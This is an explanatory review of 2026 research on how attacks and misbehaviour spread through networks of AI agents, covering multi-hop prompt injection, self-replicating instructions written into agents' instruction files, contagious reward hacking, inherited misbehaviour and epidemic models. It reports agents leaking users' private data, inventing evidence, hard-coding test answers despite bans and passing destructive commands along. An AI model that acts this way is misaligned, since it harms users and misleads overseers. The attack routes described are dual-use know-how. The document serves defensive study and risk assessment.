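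Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) shows how an attacker can exploit one agent's trust in another on a live system. On an internal company platform, more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting, messaging and trading for weeks. They ran on models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class. In one test, the attacker gave an agent the made-up job of helping another agent settle in and asked it to report back. The helper wrote a friendly questionnaire based on this short request. Over five messages, the target revealed its user's medical schedule, disability accommodation, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The attacker never contacted the target, and nothing in the helper's messages pointed back to the attacker.

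Checking with others did not always help. In a second test, three accounts controlled by the attacker contacted agents about the same invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied after what looked like careful checks. One added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions, so the attack could influence everything it did afterwards. Other agents refused, and one wrote that agreement among several accounts did not show that a request was legitimate.

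In a third test, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against another and prompted a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some of the agents invented evidence. The attacker had instructed only a few of them, so most of what spread was a belief rather than an instruction. However, an agent that believes a peer is dangerous may accept a harmful instruction to act against it.

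### Reaching an agent deep inside a system

An agent that can delete files or make payments often has no direct contact with outsiders. Liang and colleagues designed an attack that reaches such agents by following a planned route through the system. The attacker knew how the agents were connected, but could change only a web page or file that an outward-facing agent would read. The researchers tested the attack on three widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with the agents connected in five different patterns and running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1.

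The outward-facing agent passed on the attacker's instruction in 56 to 94 per cent of attempts, depending on the set-up. The whole system carried out harmful instructions, such as a destructive command, in 40 to 72 per cent of attempts, and instructions that were merely off-task, such as visiting an irrelevant web page, in 42 to 78 per cent.

Where attacks failed depended on the model. In the LangManus framework with GPT-4o, the first agent passed on harmful instructions in 62 to 72 per cent of attempts, and 40 to 54 per cent of attempts succeeded. The first agent therefore stopped more attacks than all the later agents combined. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 82 to 92 per cent got past the first agent and 54 to 72 per cent succeeded, so most of the failures happened at later agents. Testing only the first agent would have made the Claude system look even more vulnerable than it was.

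Harmful instructions sent along randomly chosen routes succeeded in no more than 10 per cent of attempts, so the high figures for planned routes apply to an attacker who knows the system's layout. Such knowledge is realistic for a system built on an unmodified public framework, but less so for a private network that its own operators have not mapped.

Instructions also fade when an agent reads from many sources. In a separate test, compromised agents sent the instruction to as many others as they could. At the seventh agent in a chain, the text still scored 0.90 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the original. In a tree, where agents branch out from a single root, the score fell to 0.21 at the sixth agent and zero at the seventh. Liang and colleagues explain this with a model in which the harmful text an agent receives is averaged with everything else it receives. But a faithful copy isn't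 enough to make an agent act on the instruction, and in the main experiment the attack usually succeeded less often in chains than in trees or stars.

### Text that agents keep passing on

In another of Microsoft's tests, the attacker let the agents choose the route. The attacker sent one agent a message, presented as a relay game, that told it to share private data about its user's wallet, choose another agent and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls charged to the users. It stopped only when the agents reached their limits on actions. The test does not show how far the message would have spread among all 100 agents. Microsoft Research also does not report how often any of its attacks failed, so these cases show that such attacks can succeed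 but not how likely they are to.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied this kind of spread more systematically in *Mind Viruses* (2026). They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes the agents that adopt it pass it on. The researchers had a language model write many candidate texts, measured how well each one spread, and repeatedly revised the best. In the first setting, six agents shared a coding project, and the agent that started with the idea could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as having adopted the idea only if that agent clearly argued for it in its own memory file.

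Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread among agents running on most of the models. A call for AI to dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Compromised Gemini agents often talked about converting or shutting out agents that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent sent commands to the cloud service that hosted it.

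In this setting, the first agent did much of the spreading itself. When it could talk to only one other agent, which had to pass the idea to the rest, adoption was low. The intermediary often adopted the idea but didn't pass it on. An attack that looks highly contagious when its source can message every agent may therefore fail when other agents have to relay it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied relaying with a chain of agents. At each step, two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history. The newly compromised agents then met new ones. Over as many as ten steps, some ideas changed a good deal. A case for AI rights became a vaguer promise to treat other minds as real, and a claim that agents depended on America became one that they depended on Linux. The altered ideas spread just as well as before. Counting how many agents pass on an attacker's message can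 therefore overstate how many are still doing what the attacker wanted.

The texts that kept their content usually told agents to copy them word for word. The researchers could also use such texts to spread specific actions, including deleting files from a user's home directory and running an installation script from an unknown source. The share of agents compromised at each step stayed roughly constant after a small early drop. *AgentWorm* (2026), a test on a widely used agent framework, reports spread over as many as five steps. Rewording was a problem there too, and the attack weakened mainly because models degraded the text as they passed it on.

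In the chain experiment, too, agents could pass on an instruction without following it exactly. Some stored the instruction but inspected the installation script before running it, so fewer agents ran it exactly as told.

### How files keep an instruction alive

An agent that has lost its conversation history can spread an instruction only if the instruction is stored somewhere the agent can read it. The agents in the chain had an ordinary memory file and a second file, SOUL.md, which the software added to the agent's standing instructions each time the agent started. Agents could edit both files. Newly compromised agents had the instruction in SOUL.md in 88 per cent of cases, and only in other files in the remaining 12 per cent.

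| Where the carrier had the instruction | New agent compromised | Carrier did not pass it on | New agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, placed there by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md, after catching it from a peer | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files only | 17% | 68% | 14% |

In the first and last rows, the spread usually failed at different steps. The agents that the researchers set up almost always tried to spread the instruction, and most failures happened because the new agent did not take it up. Agents that had the instruction only in other files mostly never tried, because they missed it or read it as information about the past rather than something to do. Moving the same text from one file to another therefore roughly tripled its chance of reaching the next agent.

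Write access to an agent's standing instructions is much more serious than write access to a file the agent may not open, so an influence graph should give the first kind of access a higher trust weight, even if nobody has used it yet. Recovery is also harder, because restarting a compromised agent clears its context but leaves the instruction file in place.

An agent's other instructions and tasks also affect the spread. Agents with blank standing instructions were easier to compromise, while a coding task often kept carriers from passing the instruction on. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission, as the section on limiting the spread explains.

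### Influence that does not show in the text

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied a bias that does not show in the meaning of the messages, unlike the harmful instructions described so far, which a careful reader could have found. Some models associate certain numbers with unrelated things, for reasons nobody fully understands. For example, one model becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal when told to love the number 613. The researchers told one agent to love such a number, had it talk to the next agent about the number, and tested whether the preference for the animal passed from agent to agent.

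The researchers used six agents, all running the small model Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated some measurements with Llama-3.1-8B. In one layout, messages went along a chain from the first agent to the last. In the other, replies also came back along the chain. They removed conversations that mentioned the target animal, which were fewer than one per cent of the total. In the one-way chain, numbers linked to lions made the first agent name a lion, on average, 427 times as often as the model normally would, but the sixth agent only 3.1 times as often. Results were similar in the two-way layout.

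Much of that increase came from talking about numbers at all, because randomly chosen numbers also made agents name lions more often. The bias can still pass between agents, but it weakens quickly and unevenly. On average, the lion numbers made the first agent name lions about 20 times as often as random numbers did, and the sixth agent about twice as often. Across ten animals, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant in nearly every case at the first three agents, but for only three animals at the sixth.

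The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, *Thought Virus* compared numbers that had made the model answer factual questions less accurately with numbers that had made it more accurate. The third agent answered 73.8 per cent of questions correctly with the first kind and 74.2 per cent with the second, a difference that was statistically significant but that few users would notice. Without any conversation about numbers, the model scored 78.7 per cent, so having such a conversation lowered accuracy more than the choice of numbers did. The March version of the paper used the phrase "viral misalignment", but the subtitle in the ICML 2026 listing refers to spreading "subliminal biases", which fits the evidence better.

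A filter that searches messages for harmful content would not flag a conversation about a favourite number. Networks that mix models should be harder to influence in this way, because the link between a number and an animal differs from model to model. Weckbecker and colleagues expect star networks to be especially vulnerable because the hub is one step from every other agent, but they did not test one.

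### Do these results apply to ordinary systems?

A strong objection to this evidence is that researchers staged all of these attacks on systems that made them easy. Lupinacci and colleagues gave their agents access to a command line, and Liang and colleagues gave the attacker a map. The agents in the mind-virus chain had little else to do, could rewrite their own standing instructions and often talked for ten turns or more. The researchers had also tuned the texts on the models they used most, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

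When Papadopoulos and colleagues made the setting more realistic, the attacks got much weaker. In their local copy of Moltbook, a message had to compete with unrelated posts, and agents were warier of strangers. Their search found no text that kept spreading there. They had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash only by adding ordinary malware that overwrote the agent's file directly. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence that any had been very successful.

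Newer models are not all safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain. Even when the researchers put the harmful text in its standing instructions, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly as well, though less well when its standing instructions were blank. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to compromise as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had rejected the call for AI supremacy in the coding project, yet both passed along harmful actions that were presented as useful routines. A model's refusal of openly hostile goals is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse a harmful order that looks like maintenance.

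Newer models have since replaced these and may resist the same texts. But Papadopoulos and colleagues used a simple search and no specialised techniques for bypassing safety training, so a skilled attacker might do better. Experience can also make a network harder to attack. After Microsoft's tests set off a discussion on the platform, one agent wrote a widely read post about privacy, and others later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before.

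Many attackers would not need an instruction that spreads. In most coding teams today, the agents share a machine, so compromising one gives access to everything on it. On an open forum, an attacker can post the same message many times. Spread matters most when the agents that outsiders can reach have few permissions and the agents behind them have many, as with the support agent and the coder. Companies create this arrangement to keep outsiders away from sensitive tools, but it protects those tools only if the agents in between do not pass on outsiders' instructions.

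## How agents pick up misbehaviour from peers without an attacker

An agent can start to misbehave after seeing a peer do so, even if nobody planted an instruction for it to follow. This seems to have happened to the Google DeepMind agents that copied false proofs and to the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. But neither incident had a comparison group, so nobody knows how many of those agents would have done the same without seeing a peer do it. Experiments that control what each agent sees can measure this.

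### A faulty test and a shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example with code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer. Vaid instructed the agents not to do this and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

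Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, into teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each team shared a record, a file of the code its members had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled the code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. In the first round, 33 per cent of agents cheated even though the record was empty.

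Vaid found the cause in the instructions for teams, where a single sentence told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Agents that worked alone but were given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The description of the grading, rather than being in a team, made these agents cheat, even though the instructions still banned cheating.

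### What one accepted cheat does

From the second round on, agents could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. The gap probably overstates the effect of exposure. Agents saw cheats only on problems where a live teammate had already cheated, and they might have been more likely to cheat on those problems anyway.

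Vaid avoided this in a later experiment by planting the record and varying only how many accepted cheats it contained. Each figure below is based on 78 agents.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single cheat produced most of the effect. The rise from no cheats to one is a reasonable estimate of the transmission probability, the chance that an agent misbehaves because of one exposure. The rise was 52 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 77 for GPT-4.1. Luna would have seemed easier to influence if only exposed agents had been measured. However, its smaller rise may partly reflect its higher starting rate, which left less room for an increase.

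Vaid pooled ten comparisons and estimated that exposure to an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119. Some of those comparisons were between exposed team members and agents working alone, so the figure probably includes some of the effect of the sentence about grading. The planted records give a cleaner measure of the effect of exposure.

How often agents copied a cheat also depended on its source. They copied it in all 84 cases when it appeared as a teammate's work, but in only 72 of 84 when the same code appeared as their own earlier attempt. They copied cheats that real agents had written in 48 of 84 cases, and cheats that the researchers had written in 11 of 84. Experiments that use hand-written misbehaviour may therefore underestimate how readily agents copy one another.

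Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and two small open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It had clearly found the fault, so it probably stayed honest even though it could have worked out how to cheat.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found the opposite order with earlier versions. Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5, so resistance isn't a fixed trait of one company's models. The cheating agents ran on small open models but still led stronger closed models to cheat, so a more capable agent isn't safe from a weaker one. Hu and colleagues also found that cheating can lead a system to send more tasks to the agents that cheat. A cheating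 agent could therefore become a hub in a system that assigns work by past scores.

### When the record marks the cheat as rejected

In several experiments, Vaid showed agents identical code containing a cheat and changed only the accompanying record. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and they copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted". In another condition, Vaid added a note below the accepted cheat that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, which cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

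Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated, which is about a third. It is hard to tell how many of the 59 were copying, because between 0 and 44 per cent of agents on the same model cheated without having seen a cheat, depending on their instructions and on what else they could see. Warnings from honest teammates worked better than the reviewer, mainly when the system had not yet accepted the cheat, as the section on limiting the spread explains.

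### Permission or a ready-made method

An accepted cheat's code shows an agent how to cheat, and its label suggests that the system tolerates cheating. Vaid's main explanation is that the label acts as permission. The best evidence for this is that the sentence about grading increased cheating among agents that had seen no code. Changing the labels also changed the rate of copying while the code stayed the same. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually caused its behaviour.

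Vaid searched one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for an activity pattern that appears when it is told that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is receiving explicit permission, agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The difference fits the explanation that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

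Having a ready-made method, rather than permission, explains why most agents copied a cheat that the system had rejected. In one experiment, 81 of 84 agents copied a cheat that the system had accepted, and 74 still did after Vaid removed the labels. Among agents working alone, an anonymous snippet of cheating code increased the number that cheated from 4 to 12 of 60. Crediting the snippet to a teammate whose work had passed made no further difference.

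Some agents may also have assumed that the test was right. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 61 to 32 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, though only from 95 to 81 per cent for Luna. If agents copied only because the record gave them permission or showed them a method, the note should have had little effect, since the acceptance still stood and the code was still visible.

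An independent study, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), came closer to separating the influence of a peer's attitude from that of its code. It put 1,260 agents into teams of three. Each agent had the same kind of faulty test but a different problem, so nobody could copy a teammate's solution. A scripted fourth member stayed silent or posted one of two messages. In one, it admitted to writing the expected answer into the code and added that "Everyone does it". In the other, it said it had left the test to fail and explained why.

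| Model | Cheated with a silent peer | With an honest peer | With a cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven models | 63% | 56% | 66% |

The overall effect of the cheating message was statistically significant, but it comes mainly from DeepSeek. The difference for Qwen could be due to chance, and Kimi agents cheated slightly less often after the message. None of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the message, so it could not have affected them. Most had already written the expected answer into their code before the peer posted anything, and exposure can change only agents that have not yet decided what to do.

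The peer's excuse spread as well. Among agents that cheated, 14 per cent called cheating normal practice after the cheating message, compared with 3 per cent when the peer was silent. A DeepSeek agent told its user that it was "Following the team's established practice". Repeating an excuse doesn't prove that the excuse caused the cheating. But the message contained only a short description of the trick and no code to copy, so DeepSeek's response is better evidence than most of Vaid's results that a peer's message can act as permission to cheat.

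Ozer and colleagues used weaker rules than Vaid, which may explain why so many of their agents cheated without encouragement. They told agents not to change the test file but did not explicitly forbid writing the expected answer into the code. They also said that the task would be accepted only when every test passed, and that three earlier attempts had failed. Some agents may have thought they were dealing with conflicting instructions rather than cheating. Vaid's agents were clearly forbidden to cheat and were told what to do if the task was impossible, so copying among them is stronger evidence of misalignment.

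Permission and method both seem to matter, and permission seems to have more effect on undecided agents. For an assessor, this means misbehaviour can spread through messages that contain no exploit, and exploits can spread even when nobody approves of them.

### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid's small teams all read one record, which acted as a hub. To test whether cheating can spread without a hub, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw only its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. In some networks, these honest agents also posted warnings. In the networks without warnings, the share of unplanted agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

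Much of the early cheating cannot have come from the planted cheater. Each network had 191 agents that Vaid had not scripted, so the 11 per cent that cheated early were about 21 agents, and at most six of them could see the planted cheat. Agents can also start to cheat just by learning that honest work fails, which may explain the rest. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that six honest teammates' correct code had failed the test, while none did after seeing an empty record.

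Across the networks, agents cheated 44 per cent of the time if they had at least one cheating neighbour and 2 per cent if they had none. This is weaker evidence of copying than the planted records, because Vaid chose the code in each planted record but only one cheater per network. The other cheaters emerged from the agents' own behaviour. Cheating also became more common with each round, so agents in later rounds were more likely to have a cheating neighbour, and they might also have been more likely to cheat for some other reason.

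An agent could also have influenced its neighbours. If it cheated in one round and they copied it, it would have cheating neighbours in the next round without having learned anything from them. The planted-record experiments show that agents do copy their neighbours, so copying very likely accounts for a good part of the gap, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how strong that effect is.

Vaid varied the shape of the networks too. Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents when the links were random and 26 per cent when an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another. With so few networks, the difference could easily be due to chance. No agent had more links than the others, so the experiment can't show what a hub would do.

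On a second problem, every agent except the planted one followed the rule in all 3,055 cases, counting each agent once per round. This suggests that cheating depends heavily on the task. It is weaker evidence that agents resist copying than the number implies, because only the planted agent's six neighbours ever saw a cheat, and in most cases the agent had nothing to copy.

### New tasks and fresh agents

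An agent could carry a habit from one task to the next. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty.

When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, a difference that could be chance with 168 agents in each group. Starting a new agent removed most of the effect, and the models had not changed, so the habit in these experiments depended mostly on what was still in the agent's context.

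Replacing a misbehaving agent with a fresh one offers less protection if the first agent has left instructions in a file that the new one obeys, as agents did in the mind-virus experiments. Operators should therefore check the memory that the new agent will read.

### Taking over misbehaviour already under way

Agents often resume work that another agent, or an earlier session of the same agent, left unfinished, and that work may already include misbehaviour. In a misalignment continuation test, researchers give a model a history of forbidden actions, usually presented as its own, and record whether it continues them.

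Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report one such test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used 500 artificial transcripts in which an agent stole model weights, sabotaged research or obtained data without permission. They cut each transcript off late in the misbehaviour, had the model under test produce the next step, and used another model to judge it. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehaviour about 94 per cent of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92 per cent, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku 58 per cent. Release date predicted the results better than size did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is larger but slightly older than Haiku 4.5, scored about 76 per cent.

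When they stopped misbehaving, most models acknowledged the earlier misbehaviour in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, though Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 48 per cent. In a network, an agent that drops a bad plan without saying so leaves it where the next agent can find it, and the operator does not learn that anything happened. The test also covered only one step, so an agent that passed might still have returned to the plan later.

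A more serious problem is that models may notice that the history isn't theirs. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the earlier messages, it disowned them in 88 per cent of the transcripts. A model that recognises an inserted history may ignore it, or may realise that it is being tested. Either would make the model look safer in the test than it is when it resumes its own work. The 88 per cent may overstate how often Opus recognised the insertions, since a model could disown messages simply because they describe bad behaviour. The researchers had no genuine transcripts of serious misbehaviour by Opus with which to check this.

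This matters less for work inherited from a peer, because the history really does come from someone else. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of handover. In each of 20 scenarios, a model with weakened safety training worked until it was about to take a harmful action. Each tested model then received the history, with the action still pending, and a single instruction to continue. The four models in the main test caused harm in 40 to 95 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. Each model ran each scenario once, so 5 per cent is a single case.

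The history that Wu and colleagues supplied included the malicious request that had started the work, so some of the harm came from models that would have obeyed that request anyway. Harm was 5 to 45 percentage points lower when the researchers made the same requests directly, and this difference is the better measure of how much harm inheriting the work adds. For some models, almost all of the harm came from willingness to follow the request.

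The high rates in Wu and colleagues' test are compatible with the low ones that Wang and colleagues found for recent models, because the tests used different models and put the agents in different situations. Wu and colleagues' agents could cite a user's request and had one action left to take, while Wang and colleagues' agents had a legitimate task to return to. Neither test included an agent that found and recruited another on its own, and Wu and colleagues state that their results do not demonstrate a chain of agents doing so.

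### Changes of attitude in conversation

Conversation with a hostile peer can also change how an agent describes itself. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had language models play more than 3,500 games in groups of three. In each of five rounds, the players talked and then chose whether to cooperate or take advantage of one another. Before and after each game, the researchers asked an ordinary player yes-or-no questions about traits such as agreeableness and willingness to manipulate people.

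In neutral games, all three players had the same neutral instructions. In mixed games, one player was told to win by any means, including lying, and another was told to value cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B's score for Machiavellianism, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.06 in the neutral games, which could be chance, and by 0.36 in the mixed games. Its agreeableness fell by 0.17 in the neutral games and 0.32 in the mixed games. DeepSeek V3.2 changed in the same direction, but Qwen2.5 72B's scores fell on most of the antisocial measures, and gpt-oss-120b changed little.

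Llama and DeepSeek changed even without a hostile player, so competition accounts for part of the shift. The extra change in the mixed games is better evidence of peer influence, but those games also included a cooperative player, so it can't be attributed to the hostile player alone. The change is also only weak evidence of misalignment, because a model can answer a questionnaire differently without doing anything forbidden. Chang and colleagues did not test whether the players later misbehaved in other work.

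### When agents follow the majority

In the experiments described so far, a single peer could change an agent's behaviour. An agent may also follow the majority of a group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In the main experiments, each of 50 agents held one opinion from a pair, A or B. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose. The agents remembered nothing between steps, not even their own previous opinion.

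Let m be the number of agents that hold A minus the number that hold B, divided by the total. It is 1 if everyone holds A, −1 if everyone holds B and 0 if the population is evenly split. For almost all models and opinions, the chance that an agent chose A closely followed one formula:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if β is large, even a modest majority almost determines their choice. The number h is the model's own preference, positive if the model favours A and negative if it favours B. Because the formula adds h to m, an h of 0.1 has the same effect on an agent's choice as moving 5 per cent of the population from B to A.

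Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a slight preference for A. In an evenly split population, the next agent has about a 60 per cent chance of choosing A. As A gains a majority, each following agent becomes more likely to choose it, and almost the whole population ends up at A. But if 95 per cent of agents hold B at the start, the next agent has only about a 4 per cent chance of choosing A, so agents that would prefer A in an evenly split group almost always choose B.

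A population settles when the share of agents that hold A equals the chance that an updating agent chooses A. That share is (1 + m)/2, and setting it equal to P(m) gives m = tanh(β(m + h)). In the example, this equation has two stable solutions, one with about 99 per cent of agents holding A and one with about 97 per cent holding B. The population tends towards A unless more than about 60 per cent of agents start with B, in which case it tends towards B even though its members prefer A.

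The unwanted solution exists only if agents follow the majority strongly enough and their own preference is weak enough. De Marzo and colleagues derived the exact condition, which is that β is greater than 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With β at 2, the limit is about 0.27, so a population with a preference of 0.1 can get stuck at B and one with a preference of 0.3 can't. The researchers checked this by starting populations with 95 per cent of agents at the less preferred opinion. The formula correctly separated the pairs of opinions that stayed there from those that returned.

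More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met the condition with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini. Within three families of open models, the larger model usually followed the majority more strongly than the smaller one. Changing how the question introduced the other agents could also change whether a pair met the condition.

The researchers then added committed agents, which never change their opinion, and later removed them. With Gemma 3 27B, a population of 50 agents that started evenly split came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". Adding 35 agents committed to "biological sex classification" moved the population to that opinion, and it stayed there after they were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect, because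 the model's own preference was too strong.

The population stays at B because each ordinary agent that updates sees nearly all the others at B and chooses B too, which gives the next agent the same reason to choose it. This doesn't require any agent to remember the committed ones. For opinions of this kind, removing the agents that started a shift may not reverse it. In the example with β at 2 and h at 0.1, the researchers' equations give a threshold of about 15 committed agents for 50 ordinary ones. The threshold also depends on where committed agents are in a network, which the section on compromised hubs covers.

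These agents had unusually little information besides the majority's opinion. They saw a list of names and opinions, could not ask for reasons and had to answer immediately. The researchers also turned off or minimised reasoning in the models that support it. An agent that has its own evidence or sees only a few peers might follow the majority much less.

### Is a reversed preference misalignment?

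De Marzo and colleagues call a population of agents collectively misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose if it started evenly split. This definition covers any reversal of a preference. The pairs they list include liberal and conservative, cats and dogs, and pizza and pasta. An operator has no reason to forbid either option in most of these pairs, so a population can be misaligned in this sense without breaking a rule.

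The definition also treats the models' own preference as the right answer. If a model learned a mistaken belief in training and its peers talk it out of that belief, the definition counts the population as misaligned because of the correction. Großmann's objection to sorting cases by their results applies here, because a target has to come from what operators want, not from what a group of agents does when left alone.

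The experiment is still useful for judging risk, because a majority could in principle favour a forbidden action as well as an opinion. Whether agents would follow it depends on how strongly they are inclined to refuse. A trained refusal would correspond to a large h in the formula, and populations with a large h did not get stuck. The results are more worrying for borderline conduct, such as whether a shortcut is acceptable, where models may have only a weak preference. De Marzo and colleagues did not test such choices, so the share of opinion pairs that can get stuck is not an estimate of how many safety rules a majority could overturn.

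The cheating experiments suggest that forbidden conduct may not need a majority to spread, and that one agent whose cheating works can be enough to start others cheating. A lone dissenter in an opinion experiment usually has little effect. In a population of 50 with β at 2, one agent changing its opinion alters the next agent's choice by at most 4 percentage points. In Vaid's planted records, by contrast, one accepted cheat raised cheating by 41 to 77 points.

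## Estimating whether misbehaviour will spread or die out

With an influence graph and some measured transmission probabilities, an assessor can estimate whether one misaligned agent will lead to many by calculating the reproduction number, R, the average number of other agents that one misaligned agent converts. If R is below 1, each wave of converts is smaller than the last and the misbehaviour dies out. If R is above 1, it can grow until few agents are left to convert. R is easy to calculate when agents meet at random, as in *Agent Smith*. In a network, the number of converts differs from one agent to the next, so the calculation has to use the whole influence graph.

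### The epidemic threshold

The standard model comes from research on diseases and computer viruses. Every agent is either sound or misaligned. A misaligned agent converts each sound agent it is linked to at a rate β, and becomes sound again at a rate δ. If β is 0.02 per hour and δ is 0.1 per hour, a misaligned agent has about a 2 per cent chance of converting a given neighbour within an hour and about a 10 per cent chance of recovering. (This β is unrelated to the one in the opinion model.)

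The map enters the calculation as a matrix A, a grid with one row and one column for each node. The entry A_ij is 1 if node j can influence node i, and 0 otherwise. Let x_i be the chance that agent i is misaligned. While misaligned agents are rare, x_i changes at the rate

β Σ_j A_ij x_j − δx_i

The first term is what the agent's neighbours add, and the second is what recovery takes away. In the pattern that grows fastest, the sum for each agent equals λx_i, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Every x_i then grows at the rate βλ − δ, which is positive only if

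β/δ > 1/λ

The value 1/λ is the epidemic threshold. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) traces this result to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti and two colleagues. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends it to many other models of spread on networks whose links work in both directions. The constant changes with the model, but the shape of the network affects the threshold only through λ.

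Suppose every agent repeatedly replaces its score with the sum of its neighbours' scores. In the long run, the scores grow by a factor of λ per step on average. In a ring, every agent has two neighbours, so the scores double each step and λ is 2. In a fully connected network of 101 agents, every agent has 100 neighbours, so λ is 100. In a star with 100 outer agents, the hub adds up 100 scores in one step, and each outer agent takes the hub's score in the next. Two steps multiply the scores by 100, so λ is the square root of 100, or 10.

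| Network of 101 agents | Links | λ | Threshold for β/δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 101 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Star | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Fully connected | 5,050 | 100 | 0.01 |

With the rates above, β/δ is 0.2, so misbehaviour would die out in the ring but could persist in the other two networks. The ring and the star have almost the same number of links, but the star's threshold is a fifth of the ring's because its links all meet at a hub. When links work in both directions, λ is at least the average number of links per agent and at most the highest number. Adding links can't lower λ, so any network with a hub linked to 100 others has a λ of at least 10.

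In very large networks, hubs can remove the threshold. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) simulated infections on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes, a few of which had a huge number of links. Infections persisted however low the spreading rate (β/δ) was, but at a low level. The approximate formula gives about 7 per cent of nodes infected when β/δ is 0.1 and about 0.3 per cent when it is 0.05. This low-level persistence matched records of 814 real computer viruses, whose strains typically survived for 6 to 14 months while infecting only a tiny share of computers. A company with a hundred agents is too small for this result to apply and does have a threshold.

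### What the threshold leaves out

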